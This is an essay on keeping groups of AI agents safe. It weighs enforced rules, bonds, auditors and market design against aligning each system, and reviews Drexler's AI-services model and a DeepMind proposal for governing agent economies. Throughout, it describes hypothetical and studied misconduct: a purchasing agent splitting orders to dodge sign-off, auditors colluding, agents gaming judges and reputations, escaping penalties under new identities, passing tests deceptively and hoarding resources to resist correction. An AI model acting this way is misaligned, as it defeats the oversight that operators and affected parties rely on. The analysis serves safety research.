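# Institutional safety and single-system alignment as strategies for multi-agent AI

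## The two strategies and what each has to show

AI systems increasingly work in groups, buying and selling for their owners, handing tasks to one another and checking one another's output. There are two competing views on how to keep such groups safe. The institution-first view is that safety should come mainly from the rules, incentives and checks around the systems, much as a society relies on contracts, courts and auditors to deal with people whose motives nobody can inspect. The alignment-first view is that no such arrangement can restrain a capable system with the wrong goals, so developers must get the goals right first.

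Suppose a manufacturer uses one AI system to buy parts, one to sell surplus stock and one to audit the other two. The firm wants the buyer to get sound parts at a low price. During training, however, large orders happened to coincide with good ratings, and the buyer learned the unintended goal of spending as much as it can. On most days both goals lead to the same orders. But when a supplier offers a bulk contract that the firm does not need, the buyer splits it into a dozen small orders, each just below the amount that requires a manager's signature.

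Training does produce accidents of this sort. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-game experiment in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The trained systems learned to head right. When the researchers moved the coin, the systems still cleared the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

An alignment-first team would treat the buyer's goal as the problem. It would test the buyer in cases where spending and thrift conflict, look for signs of the wrong goal in its reasoning, retrain it, and keep it off the job until it passed the tests. The risk is that the buyer might behave well only in tests. An institution-first team would assume that some goals will always be wrong and would change the conditions the buyer works under. It would add up orders by supplier so that splitting them achieves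 nothing, keep a log that the buyer cannot alter, use an auditor from a different developer, and require a bond that the buyer forfeits for misconduct. This could still fail if the auditor missed the pattern or colluded with the buyer.

Both ideas predate the AI systems they are now applied to. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed running software as a market in which programs pay one another for memory and processor time. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson (2009) argued that sharing a workable law with future robots matters more than agreeing with them on values. The alignment-first view instead draws on a scenario in which one superintelligent system becomes what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world order that nobody else can threaten or restrain.

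### Terms

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. An AI system is aligned when its own goals and dispositions match what its developers and users intend. A misaligned agent pursues goals they did not intend, even when its behavior doesn't reveal them. The buyer was therefore already misaligned on the days when its orders were faultless.

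An institution is a set of rules with someone or something to detect breaches and impose consequences. Economists often use the word more broadly. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) adopts the economist Douglass North's definition, which covers any constraint that people devise to structure their dealings, including customs. Pierucci and colleagues use a narrower definition, based on a grammar from the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom. In that grammar, a norm states who must or must not do what, and when. A rule adds an "Or Else", a sanction for those who disobey. An instruction in an agent's prompt and a value instilled by training are therefore only norms, because their force depends on the agent's disposition to follow them.

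The enforcer is whoever monitors for breaches, judges whether one has occurred and imposes the penalty, whether a person, a program or another AI system. In the firm, the auditing agent might do the monitoring, a manager the judging, and the payment system might impose the penalty. Collusion is coordination among agents against the interests of those the institution should protect, as when the auditing agent lets the split orders pass in exchange for a favour.

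Miller and Drexler pointed out that software can also prevent violations of a rule, whereas human law can mostly only penalise them. For example, the firm's payment system can reject the thirteenth order.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared written rules with such blocks in a workflow close to the firm's. A planning agent holds a confidential file. It can pass the file to a specialist inside its own organisation or to a more rewarding one outside, which the file's original terms forbid without approval. Without a written rule or a guard, language models sent the file outside in 46 of 384 runs (12.0%). A detailed written rule cut this to zero. A guard program that checked each action against the original terms also cut it to zero, but only by blocking the forbidden transfer in the 51 runs where the models attempted it. A weaker guard, which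 relied on a permission label that ordinary changes to the file could alter, let 22 violations through.

The written rule in this experiment was not an institution by the definitions above, because nothing enforced it. Its perfect score is evidence about how readily these models follow instructions, which is closer to alignment than to institutional safety. Abdullah X gave none of the models a hostile goal, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same rule would work with the firm's buyer.

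### Two ways for a group of agents to fail

The buyer that split its orders was a misaligned agent breaking a rule, but harm can also come from agents that each do what their operators asked. Suppose instead that the buyer has the right goal, and that a dozen other manufacturers use similar buyers. When a rumour of a shortage spreads, each buyer sensibly orders two months ahead, and together the orders create the shortage, even though an audit of any one firm's books would find nothing wrong.

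*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes this pattern among agents that draw on a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand, but together the withdrawals deplete the reserve and reduce later service for the group. Pricing programs are another example. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites economic research in which such programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without exchanging messages. Agents can therefore collude even if none of them has a goal its owner would reject.

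Teams can go wrong on ethical matters too. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, some set in a consultancy and some in a software company. The teams served the business goals better but followed the specified standards of behaviour less closely. The transcripts suggest that the division of labour was responsible: agents working on a narrow sub-problem dropped constraints that applied to the whole job, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones. Because some of the agents were themselves misaligned, the study is not a pure example of aligned agents forming a misaligned team, and such examples are hard to find. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues that aligned agents can form a misaligned collective, concedes that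 none of the studies it reviews on this point established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one failure as evidence about the other. If well-behaved agents can jointly cause harm, aligning each of them separately may not be enough, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) also argues. But this does not show that an institution could constrain an agent that is trying to get around its rules. The rumour-driven buyers would probably welcome a rule that rationed orders, while the misaligned buyer would look for a loophole.

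Better alignment might prevent some joint harm, since a buyer that cared about the whole industry would hold back if it could see the other orders. Often it cannot, so it needs an outside signal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents for the harm they cause others. An agent that adds material to a shared database would pay a fee that rises with the share of duplicates, because clutter makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. But agents could try to dodge the fee instead of paying it, so this approach still depends on whether they obey the rules.

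### When obeying a rule pays

The economics of crime offers a way to state that question exactly. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders on this account share everyone's basic motivation and differ in their benefits and costs. Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, gives a later version that starts from a person's present income W. With a gain g from the crime, a punishment worth f and a probability P of conviction, the expected utility of offending is

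P·U(W − f) + (1 − P)·U(W + g),

and the person offends if this exceeds U(W), the utility of staying put. For someone who is neutral towards risk, so that utility rises in step with money, W cancels out and only the gain, the loss and the probability remain.

Applied to agents, this gives the compliance condition. An agent gains G if its breach goes unnoticed. With probability p the enforcer catches it, and it then loses S. Obeying pays better when

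(1 − p)G < pS.

| Gain G | Penalty S | Chance of detection p | Expected gain (1 − p)G | Expected loss pS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.2 | 80 | 100 | complies |
| 100 | 500 | 0.1 | 90 | 50 | breaks the rule |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.2 | 800 | 100 | breaks the rule |

If the buyer would gain 100 from a breach and has posted a bond of 500, the auditor must catch more than one breach in six to deter it. If the auditor catches only one in ten, the bond must exceed 900. If the gain rises to 1,000, the bond must exceed 4,000 when the auditor catches one breach in five. With the bond still at 500, the auditor would have to catch more than two in three.

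The margin in the first row is smaller than it looks, because the formula assumes that an agent loses its gain when caught. An agent that has copied a secret file keeps what it learned. In that case the condition becomes G < pS, and both sides equal 100 in the first row. Pierucci and colleagues' simpler requirement, that the sanction exceed the largest gain from deviating, is enough only if every breach is sanctioned.

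When a guard blocks an attempt without imposing a penalty, S is zero and the agent loses nothing by trying. The inequality can then never hold, so safety depends entirely on the guard recognising each attempt. In Abdullah X's experiment, the weaker guard blocked at least one attempt in 32 runs, and 8 of those runs still ended in a violation.

Studies of people give the model fair support. Most studies in Eide's survey found that a higher probability of punishment deters crime and that greater severity also deters it, but less. Laboratory subjects, however, often depart from the expected-utility rule. Applying the model to agents is also difficult because G and S have to be measured by what matters to the agent. A fine of 500 deters the buyer only to the extent that losing the money interferes with its goal.

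Alignment also enters the same inequality. Eide counts guilt among the disadvantages of crime for the offender, and an agent that shares the firm's aims gains nothing by cheating it, so even a lax auditor and a small bond are enough to deter it. Pierucci and colleagues instead want to rely entirely on formal sanctions, because AI systems may lack any reliable counterpart to guilt or concern for reputation.

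The dispute between the two strategies is largely about whether capable agents can lower p, void S or raise G. Eide remarks that some human offenders are better than others at concealment. The buyer lowers p when it splits its orders, and could lower it much further if the auditor kept silent. In the first row, a buyer acting alone loses 20 on average by cheating. If the auditor's silence brings p to zero, the buyer gains 100, which it can share with the auditor. It voids S if it can forfeit its identity and carry on under a new one. G rises whenever the firm trusts the buyer with larger sums, even if the buyer does nothing to bring that about.

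Institutions can push the same quantities the other way. Better logs raise p, and narrow permissions keep G small. Tomašev and colleagues propose securing S in advance by requiring an agent to deposit its stake before it may accept high-consequence tasks. The outcome depends on which of these opposing effects grows faster as agents become more capable.

### Three claims about institutions and alignment

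The boldest institution-first claim is that institutions can replace alignment. Pierucci and colleagues come closest to it when they write that agents "may retain arbitrary internal goals" so long as misaligned coordination brings no expected net gain. Even so, they describe their scheme as a complement to training from human feedback. They argue for it partly on grounds of scale. Ruling out bad combinations among 100 agents would require examining 4,950 pairs, whereas inspectors need to verify a fixed set of rules only once, however many agents join. But that verification includes checking that sanctions exceed the gains from deviating, and those gains depend on what the agents want. Inspectors who know nothing about an agent's goals can't be sure that a sanction is large enough. Defenders of the claim must therefore show that enforcers can put an upper bound on those gains, and ensure that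 sanctions exceed it, without knowing the agents' goals.

The opposite extreme is the claim that institutions are useless without alignment. Examples of agents evading a rule are not enough to establish this, since human institutions survive a good deal of evasion. Defenders of the claim have to show that a capable misaligned agent could break the compliance condition under any arrangement people could realistically build, and that delay or partial restraint would be worth little. The claim is easiest to defend if a singleton forms, because there would be no enforcer above the singleton. Bostrom thought a singleton was a plausible outcome if one agency gained a decisive technological lead and used it to keep others from catching up. A reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, makes the more modest point that an AI which truly wanted what people want would in principle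 be far better than one that merely traded with them. That is a reason to value alignment, but it is compatible with institutions that work.

A third position, between these two, is that institutions add to alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) takes this position on law, presenting it as a support for other approaches to alignment. Tomašev and colleagues take it on economies of agents. They are concerned with patchwork AGI, general capability that arises from many agents working together though none has it alone, an idea they trace in part to Drexler's model of task-bounded AI services. They propose four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market layer comes first, yet they say that its effectiveness depends on the properties of the agents in it, and that these "must all be individually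 aligned". Supporters of this position have less to prove, because no single layer has to hold by itself. They still have to show that the layers would fail for largely unrelated reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues assume, because an auditor built on the same model as the buyer may overlook exactly the orders that the buyer's own safety training failed to prevent.

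## Drexler's case for AI services instead of one general agent

The alignment-first view is easiest to defend if the most capable AI turns out to be a single agent that nobody can restrain. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had proposed software markets with Miller in 1988, doubted that AI had to develop that way. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which many task-bounded services, rather than one agent, provide general capability. One service might translate documents while another designs aircraft parts. Each could far outperform human experts at its task, and together they could do whatever a general agent could.

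Drexler was responding to a scenario that Bostrom had developed at length in 2014, in which an AI system improves itself until it surpasses humanity and then pursues its own goals in the world. Drexler thought people had imagined AI this way because human minds were the only intelligent systems they knew. By the late 2010s, they could instead look at how developers built AI and what customers used it for.

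Drexler offered CAIS partly as a forecast and partly as advice. He argued that developers already worked roughly this way and should continue. He expected them to accept the advice because it would not slow them down.

### From automated research to general capability

AI research and development consists of many separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, designing chips and testing finished products. None of these tasks requires competence at everything. People do these tasks, so anyone who expects AI to automate human work in general should expect it to automate AI research too, one task at a time.

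In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) pointed out that learning systems were already building neural networks better than human designers could. People still had to choose which kinds of network the systems searched through, but each improvement in the tools made the next one quicker to find. The mathematician I. J. Good had predicted such a feedback loop in the 1960s and called it an intelligence explosion. In Drexler's version, the loop improves a shared stock of techniques, and no system has to rewrite itself.

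Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A group of services that can build a new service whenever a user asks for one meets this definition, even if each service does only one job. He coined a new term because people usually picture an agent when they hear "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

Agents still exist in this model, as products. A driverless car is an agent because it plans and acts on its surroundings, and Drexler also counts it as a service. He considers it unnecessary to build a general agent that does its own research internally and modifies itself. Its developers would have to build every capability that the services need and also fit them all into one system. He sees no practical gain that would justify the extra difficulty and danger.

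Someone or something must still decide which services to build, connect them, and notice when the result is wrong. Drexler treats this coordination as more bounded jobs: interpreting a request, choosing components, supplying resources, and monitoring quality. Much of the later criticism amounts to doubt that coordination can be split up so neatly.

### Why bounded services should be safer

Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, arguing similarly around 1990 that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery.

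Drexler accepts this reasoning for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but says it does not apply to a system whose task is to translate a text. Once the translation is finished, the system gains nothing by preventing its own shutdown the following week. Bostrom had also held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler argues from this that a translation system could know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives and still have no goal beyond translating the text it was given.

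Limits on resources reinforce the limits on the task. If developers penalise wasted time and computation during training, they select against systems that spend either on unrelated plans. They can also control what information a service receives, restrict its size and clear its memory between jobs. Developers can apply these external controls without understanding how the network works internally.

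Separating development from use is meant to make behaviour more predictable. Developers can train a system in one place, test it, release a fixed version, and pool the experience of all the copies to build the next version. If N copies are running and developers correct each new fault as soon as one copy runs into it, the chance that any particular copy is the one affected is at most 1/N, or one in a million for a million copies. This holds only if the first failure is visible and the correction arrives before the other copies fail. Correcting faults this way offers little protection against a fault that affects all copies at once, or against a misaligned system that hides its behaviour.

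Drexler also considers how to stop an AI adviser from manipulating its client. Suppose the client adopts its plan with probability q. The plan is worth V if adopted, and the client otherwise gets V₀. An adviser that developers score on the final outcome has an expected score of

qV + (1 − q)V₀.

Whenever V exceeds V₀, the adviser can raise this score either by improving the plan or by pressing the client to accept it. If developers instead score the adviser only on V, the value of the plan if the client adopts it, the score no longer depends on q, and persuading the client does not raise it. Drexler concedes that competition could bring the problem back, because advisers that tell customers what they like to hear may attract the most customers.

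In the compliance condition, these limits lower G and independent checks raise p. But much of the safety depends on alignment, since a service whose goal gives it no use for resources beyond its task gains little by stealing them. The systems that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin were also trained on a bounded task, and they learned a goal their trainers did not intend. CAIS therefore needs either training that reliably produces bounded goals or outside controls that still hold when training fails.

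### Designing a drug with separate services

Drexler tests the idea on an example from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which takes the alignment-first view. Soares imagined a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments.

Drexler replies that medical research doesn't have to be a single task. His sketch of how AI services could handle engineering design, adapted to a cancer drug, would work roughly as follows. A conversational service discusses with doctors which tumour they want to treat and which side effects patients could tolerate. A second service turns the answers into a technical specification. Several competing services propose molecules, others simulate how each molecule would behave in the body, and critics check the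 surviving proposals for signs of toxicity or faulty reasoning. Another service, which has learned from large collections of text what people approve of, flags anything patients or regulators would probably object to. The researchers receive a short list with the costs and risks of each candidate and decide which to test on people.

No service in this chain has the job of curing cancer, so none has an obvious reason to kidnap anyone. If a proposer recommends a poisonous molecule, the molecule still has to get past simulators and critics with different objectives. Drexler argues that collusion would be hard among sufficiently varied critics. The process also includes human approval, since the law already requires it for clinical trials.

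The risk is greater for management jobs, such as dividing the budget among projects, ordering equipment and deciding which lines of research to drop. Drexler assigns these jobs to other AI services under human supervision. If the researchers hand all of them to a single service and let it run for a year, it will have a broad goal, a large budget and good reasons to acquire more money and equipment. It would closely resemble the agent in Soares's example. The arrangement's safety depends on people keeping these jobs separate even when combining them would be more convenient.

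### What Drexler does not claim

Services able to build anything could also build a self-modifying general agent, and Drexler expected that somebody would use them to do so unless others actively prevented it. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thought that interacting services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, and that this possibility needed further study. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published his work, had already called the range of safe applications an open question in a summary of one of his earlier reports.

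Drexler hoped that powerful services would arrive before general agents did, so that people could use them to design defences, watch for rogue systems and help solve the alignment problem. He advised avoiding the general problem of aligning an AI with human values until someone had solved it, but he did not say that it doesn't need solving.

When Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, he wrote that his reframing was meant to widen the discussion without replacing the concern about agents. He added that dangerous superintelligent agents might emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. In a follow-up proposal, he wrote that safety would require systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, and that this might take more coordination than people can easily manage.

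### The pull from tools to agents

If agents are more useful than services, people will build them whatever the risks. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, found Drexler's model persuasive in many respects but could not see why the pressure to build agents would be weak. Several people he sent the review to pointed him to an older argument that tools tend to become agents, made in an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern and a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment-first view.

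Part of the argument is economic. A program that trades on its own will outcompete one that recommends trades and waits for approval, and its owner doesn't have to pay someone to approve its trades. The other part is about thinking. Alexander observes that intelligent creatures constantly choose where to look, what to read and whom to ask. A system that makes these choices well may learn and reason better than one that passively processes whatever it receives. If agency does improve thinking in this way, developers who want the most intelligent system will end up building an agent.

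Alexander had two further doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have so few past examples that a system would need something like common sense drawn from many fields. And if developers produce that common sense by training systems in simulated worlds, the process might resemble evolution closely enough to create agents with their own drives, possibly before anyone noticed.

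Drexler agrees that some services will need common sense, broad knowledge and the ability to learn on the job, but he denies that this makes them agents with open-ended goals. He also accepts that training in lifelike environments brings particular risks, but argues that systems can use the resulting skills for bounded tasks.

Drexler's answer to the economic argument depends on how fast a decision has to be made. Missile defence and high-frequency trading leave no time for a person to intervene, and he expects people to hand such decisions to AI. Strategic decisions can be made more slowly, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Leaders can therefore benefit from the system's judgement without giving up their authority, which they will want to keep anyway.

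This is plausible for generals and chief executives, but most work falls between missile defence and grand strategy. A purchasing department makes hundreds of decisions a week that are neither urgent enough to exclude people nor important enough to justify a director's time. The firm in the earlier example let its buyer place small orders unsupervised for this reason. A company could hand over such decisions one by one until an agent ran the whole department, while its directors still chose the strategy.

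Readers of Alexander's review also debated what turns a tool into an agent. One proposed that the ingredients are continuous learning from the world and a model of the world detailed enough to include the system itself. He expected financial trading programs to acquire both first. David Krueger, then a doctoral student working on the question, replied that developers have more control than this suggests, because they can build "myopic" systems, which do not optimize for the later effects of their outputs. He still thought it important to investigate whether agency could emerge in systems that nobody intended as agents.

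### Soares's dilemma

In 2022, Nate Soares reviewed several alignment proposals and asked whether they addressed what he considered the hardest part of the problem. He expected that AI capabilities would at some point start to generalise very widely, and the training that had kept the systems well behaved would not keep up. He thought a plan that did not address this moment was of little use.

He challenged Drexler's plan with a dilemma. Dividing intelligence into services may leave out whatever makes it powerful, and the services will then be too weak to matter. Otherwise, one of the services will contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again. In the drug example, a proposer that only recombines known compounds might never find the cure, while one that understands biology well enough to find it might also understand the researchers, the laboratory and its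 own position there.

Drexler replied that Soares had confused the services model with a separate argument about collusion. That argument does not depend on the systems being limited in intelligence. Its claim is that collusion among highly intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that developers would naturally create. He therefore rejects the first half of the dilemma. He answers the second half by arguing that an untrustworthy component can still be useful if other components check it.

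Whether this is enough depends on what the dangerous component produces. A laboratory can test the proposer's molecules, and a poisonous one will probably kill cells in a dish before it reaches a patient. A five-year research strategy is much harder to check, because the critics would have to foresee the same consequences as the system that wrote it. Soares's objection is therefore stronger for services that plan over long periods than for those whose results others can easily test. Soares complains that the plan avoids the central problem, but Drexler intended that, and it would be worthwhile if the services helped people solve the problem later.

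### Time to prepare, and misuse

Drexler's defence against rogue agents requires a period in which responsible people have superintelligent services and no hostile general agent yet exists. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, questioned whether there would be such a period, because somebody could connect the services into a general agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they existed.

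Drexler argues that few people would have a reason to build a general agent because AI services would already meet most needs. He also argues that building one would take conceptual breakthroughs that the services would not require. But the lack of incentive would protect the world only if nobody built one, and Drexler expected that somebody would. The second argument has become weaker since 2019. By 2023, Drexler had concluded from the progress of language models that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, which would leave less time to prepare.

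Misuse would be a problem even if every service worked perfectly. Drexler lists criminals, hostile militaries and companies that sell addictive products among the likely users, and he said in his talk that he worried more about what people would do with AI than about what AI systems would decide to do. Alexander adds a concern from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI may be better at maximising easily measured things, such as clicks or profits, than at providing real value to users. If so, it may strengthen some of society's worst tendencies.

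Drexler suggests using AI to detect and resist bad actors, and using models of human approval to give vaguer aims more weight. Someone has to apply both remedies. A service that designs a pathogen at its client's request is aligned with that client, and splitting the work among ten services won't help if all ten obey. In such cases, the institution has to restrain people by controlling who may use which services. CAIS contributes little to this beyond providing more places to apply those controls.

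### The forecast compared with AI in 2026

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models had developed differently, since a single general technology could translate, write code, summarise documents and answer medical questions. He accepted that this substantially weakened, but did not destroy, his argument that a general system would be harder to build than a set of services. He kept a revised version of the idea, in which developers adapt a general model to a focused role through further training or instructions.

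By 2026, developers were running general-purpose models as agents that work on an assignment for hours, use tools and revise their plans along the way. These agents appeared before AI services had become comprehensive. The same model often acts as both a service and an agent, translating a paragraph for one customer and managing a software project for another. Events have favoured Alexander over Drexler on how strong the incentives to build agents are, since customers wanted systems that finish the work and developers supplied them.

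Other parts of the forecast have been more accurate. Developers still mostly train models centrally and release fixed versions, and by 2023 they were using language models to generate training data and assess the output of other models. On large tasks, a lead agent commonly divides the work among sub-agents with their own instructions and tools, and another agent may review the results. This looks much like Drexler's diagram of a design system and suggests he was right about the practical advantages of dividing complex work.

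Drexler later adapted his proposal to general models. *The Open Agency Model* recommends "open agencies", in which people give guidance and AI systems divide the planning and execution among themselves. The components exchange plans in a form that others can read, and they can reject a plan that is poorly explained. A commenter objected that any sensible general system would also write out its plans, and that reading a plan is no substitute for examining the model that produced it. Many agents in 2026 write out their plans, including those that work alone, so legible plans no longer distinguish an open agency from a single agent.

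The evidence that dividing roles is safe is weaker than the evidence that it is useful. The teams that Shen and colleagues studied overlooked constraints on the whole job after dividing it up. Drexler's scheme could include a service that checks the finished work against those constraints, but the same teams also failed to correct misaligned members, so adding a reviewer does not guarantee that problems will be corrected.

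The roles are also less separate than Drexler originally imagined. In 2019, Alexander explained CAIS by saying that nobody could ask a service for running presidential campaigns to design a rocket. But the planner, worker and critic in a modern team may all be copies of one model that can do both. Each copy stays in its role because of its instructions and permissions, and it would have the knowledge to leave that role if those failed.

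A later essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, defends a different part of the original case. It says that current systems have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. It argues that there is no reason to expect animal-like drives by default, because developers selected these systems for performing tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for survival. This is a fair objection to the assumption that any intelligent system must seek power. It is less reassuring about systems whose users give them an ambitious goal, and Drexler admitted in 2023 that language models could readily act out the worst kinds of agent if prompted to.

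The boundaries in CAIS now depend largely on how each operator sets up its agents. A company can remove most of the limits Drexler relied on without changing the underlying model, by giving its purchasing agent a longer deadline, a larger budget and permission to start sub-agents.

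## The 2025 proposal for governing economies of agents

An operator that loosens the limits on its own agents can harm people it never deals with, because those agents trade with others. In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin, Jacobs, Krier and Osindero of Google DeepMind proposed building many such limits into the market itself. Their paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, describes the rules, checks and penalties they think an economy of agents would need.

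The proposal starts from patchwork AGI, the possibility that general capability will first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Its example is a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent takes the assignment and coordinates the work. Another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and profit figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then writes up the results.

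Such groups are to be expected because paying for the most powerful model on every job is wasteful if a cheap specialist does most jobs well enough. Customers will therefore want specialists, and agents that can find and hire them. Developers who test each model before release could then miss the point at which the group becomes dangerous, because nobody releases the group as a whole. The DeepMind authors also worry that businesses could link up large numbers of agents before anyone has built the safeguards, since common protocols make agents cheaper to connect.

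The financial example is already dated, because a single general-purpose agent can now do every step of such a report. The authors expected their safeguards to be useful in that case too, since general agents would also interact and could cause harm together.

### How aligned agents can fail together

The case for regulating such a market does not depend on any agent having bad goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. More than forty researchers wrote it, including Franklin and Krier of the DeepMind team.

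Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the driving conventions of different countries. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance and the other to the left. Either rule works if all drivers follow it, but in 40 simulated encounters the pair failed to clear a path 31 times, compared with twice for models without this training.

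Conflict arises when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. An AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This helps the user, but if everyone's assistant does it, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will keep. Hammond and colleagues also describe a test of 15 language models that had to share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

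Agents collude when they cooperate where people need them to compete. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Economists found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with competition. The programs had apparently learned that undercutting a rival was unprofitable.

Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent is not enough, because agents that faithfully serve people with conflicting interests can end up in conflict themselves. They use "alignment" narrowly, to mean that an agent serves whoever it works for. Even with wider concern for others, the two driving models would have needed a common rule, because both could have cared about everyone on the road and still blocked the ambulance.

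The language models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, since more capable agents may also be better at acting on the incentives that cause them.

### Joining the market

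The DeepMind proposal has four layers, from market design to regulation. They are meant to provide defence in depth, so that harm occurs only if all four fail. The proposal describes the market layer in the most detail.

The DeepMind proposal would have agents trade in a sandbox economy, a market whose exchanges with the outside world are closed off or gated. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which had developed the idea a few months earlier, argued that partial isolation could keep a crash among agents from spreading to the wider economy. Complete isolation was not an option, because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". A purchasing agent, for example, has to be able to buy real parts. A market is valuable because it affects the world, but any channel through which it does so could also let a dangerous agent out. The DeepMind proposal calls this the leakage problem, and suggests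 beginning with narrow uses that people can easily control.

If the manufacturer in the earlier example wants its buyer to trade in such a market, it first registers the buyer in a central directory. The directory issues an unforgeable cryptographic identifier and links it to the manufacturer's verified legal identity. Any agent the buyer creates must be linked to the same identity. These links prevent the buyer from escaping a penalty by returning under a new name, and they give an injured supplier someone to sue.

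The firm also registers the buyer's role. The market's software gives a purchasing agent access to catalogues and order forms but not, for instance, to other firms' customer records. Firewalls divide the market into sections, so an agent in the section for running code can call one in the section for sensitive data only through a gateway that monitors the request.

For high-consequence work, the buyer places its stake in escrow, an account that neither side can draw on alone. If an independent AI overseer finds that the buyer acted maliciously or negligently, the stake goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

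Payment would run through smart contracts, programs that release money automatically when set conditions hold. Such a program can confirm that a file arrived on Tuesday, but it cannot assess the quality of the market analysis in the file. AI judges would do that by comparing the work with the contract and returning a pass or a fail. Because an agent might try to manipulate its judge instead of doing the work, the proposal calls for independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly.

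### Keeping order among the agents

Penalties would extend beyond a single contract because an agent's reputation would determine which jobs it could get. After a serious breach, the market would revoke the agent's identity, freeze its stake and flag its past transactions for investigation. Overseers would also search the network of transactions for signs of collusion, such as payments that travel in a circle or supposed competitors whose prices move together.

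Agents can game a reputation system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a later paper on how agents should hand work to one another, points out that an agent could build a spotless record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. It suggests replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills, so that a record of ordering stationery on time would not qualify an agent to negotiate a factory lease. This helps only if the issuers are honest and know what they are certifying.

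Besides the fee for cluttering shared databases, the DeepMind paper considers a tiny tax on each interaction, modelled on proposals to tax rapid financial trading. Sending an offer costs an agent almost nothing, so it can flood a supplier with thousands of them to wear down its negotiating position. A small charge on each offer would be negligible for an ordinary buyer but expensive for an agent that sends thousands. The paper cautions that such taxes have drawbacks. An obvious one is that they also make useful exchanges more expensive.

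Circuit breakers, which stock exchanges already use, would slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal. In the rumoured shortage, the market might first raise fees or limit the rate of orders for that one part. Only a wider disturbance would justify pausing all non-essential activity while overseers looked for the cause.

The proposal would also limit the concentration of wealth and computing power, because a group of agents that outcompetes everyone else could use them to resist correction. Overseers would flag agents, owners or groups that accumulate an outsized share, and regulators could tax excessive holdings. In an emergency, the market could impose strict quotas or switch off tools that let agents modify themselves.

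### Standards, monitoring and law

An agent would have to meet minimum standards before entering the market. It must resist instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, keep a record of its decisions, run inside its own restricted environment, and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to. Because the agent may have passed parts of its job to other agents, someone would also have to keep track of those parts and be able to stop them.

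Monitoring is meant to catch what the rule-makers did not anticipate. Human overseers and automated systems would watch for sudden jumps in what a group of agents can do, especially when the group is also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. Under the proposal, analysts would also examine the network for a cluster of agents consolidating into an "intelligence core". Such a core would indicate that patchwork AGI had arrived, which tests of individual agents would not reveal.

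The regulatory layer connects the market to courts, insurers and governments. When many agents contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to say which one caused it. Corporate law can hold a company liable without settling which employee was at fault, and the proposal suggests something similar for groups of agents. Insurers could charge more to cover risky agents and refuse to cover the worst, which would keep the worst agents out if the market required insurance for entry.

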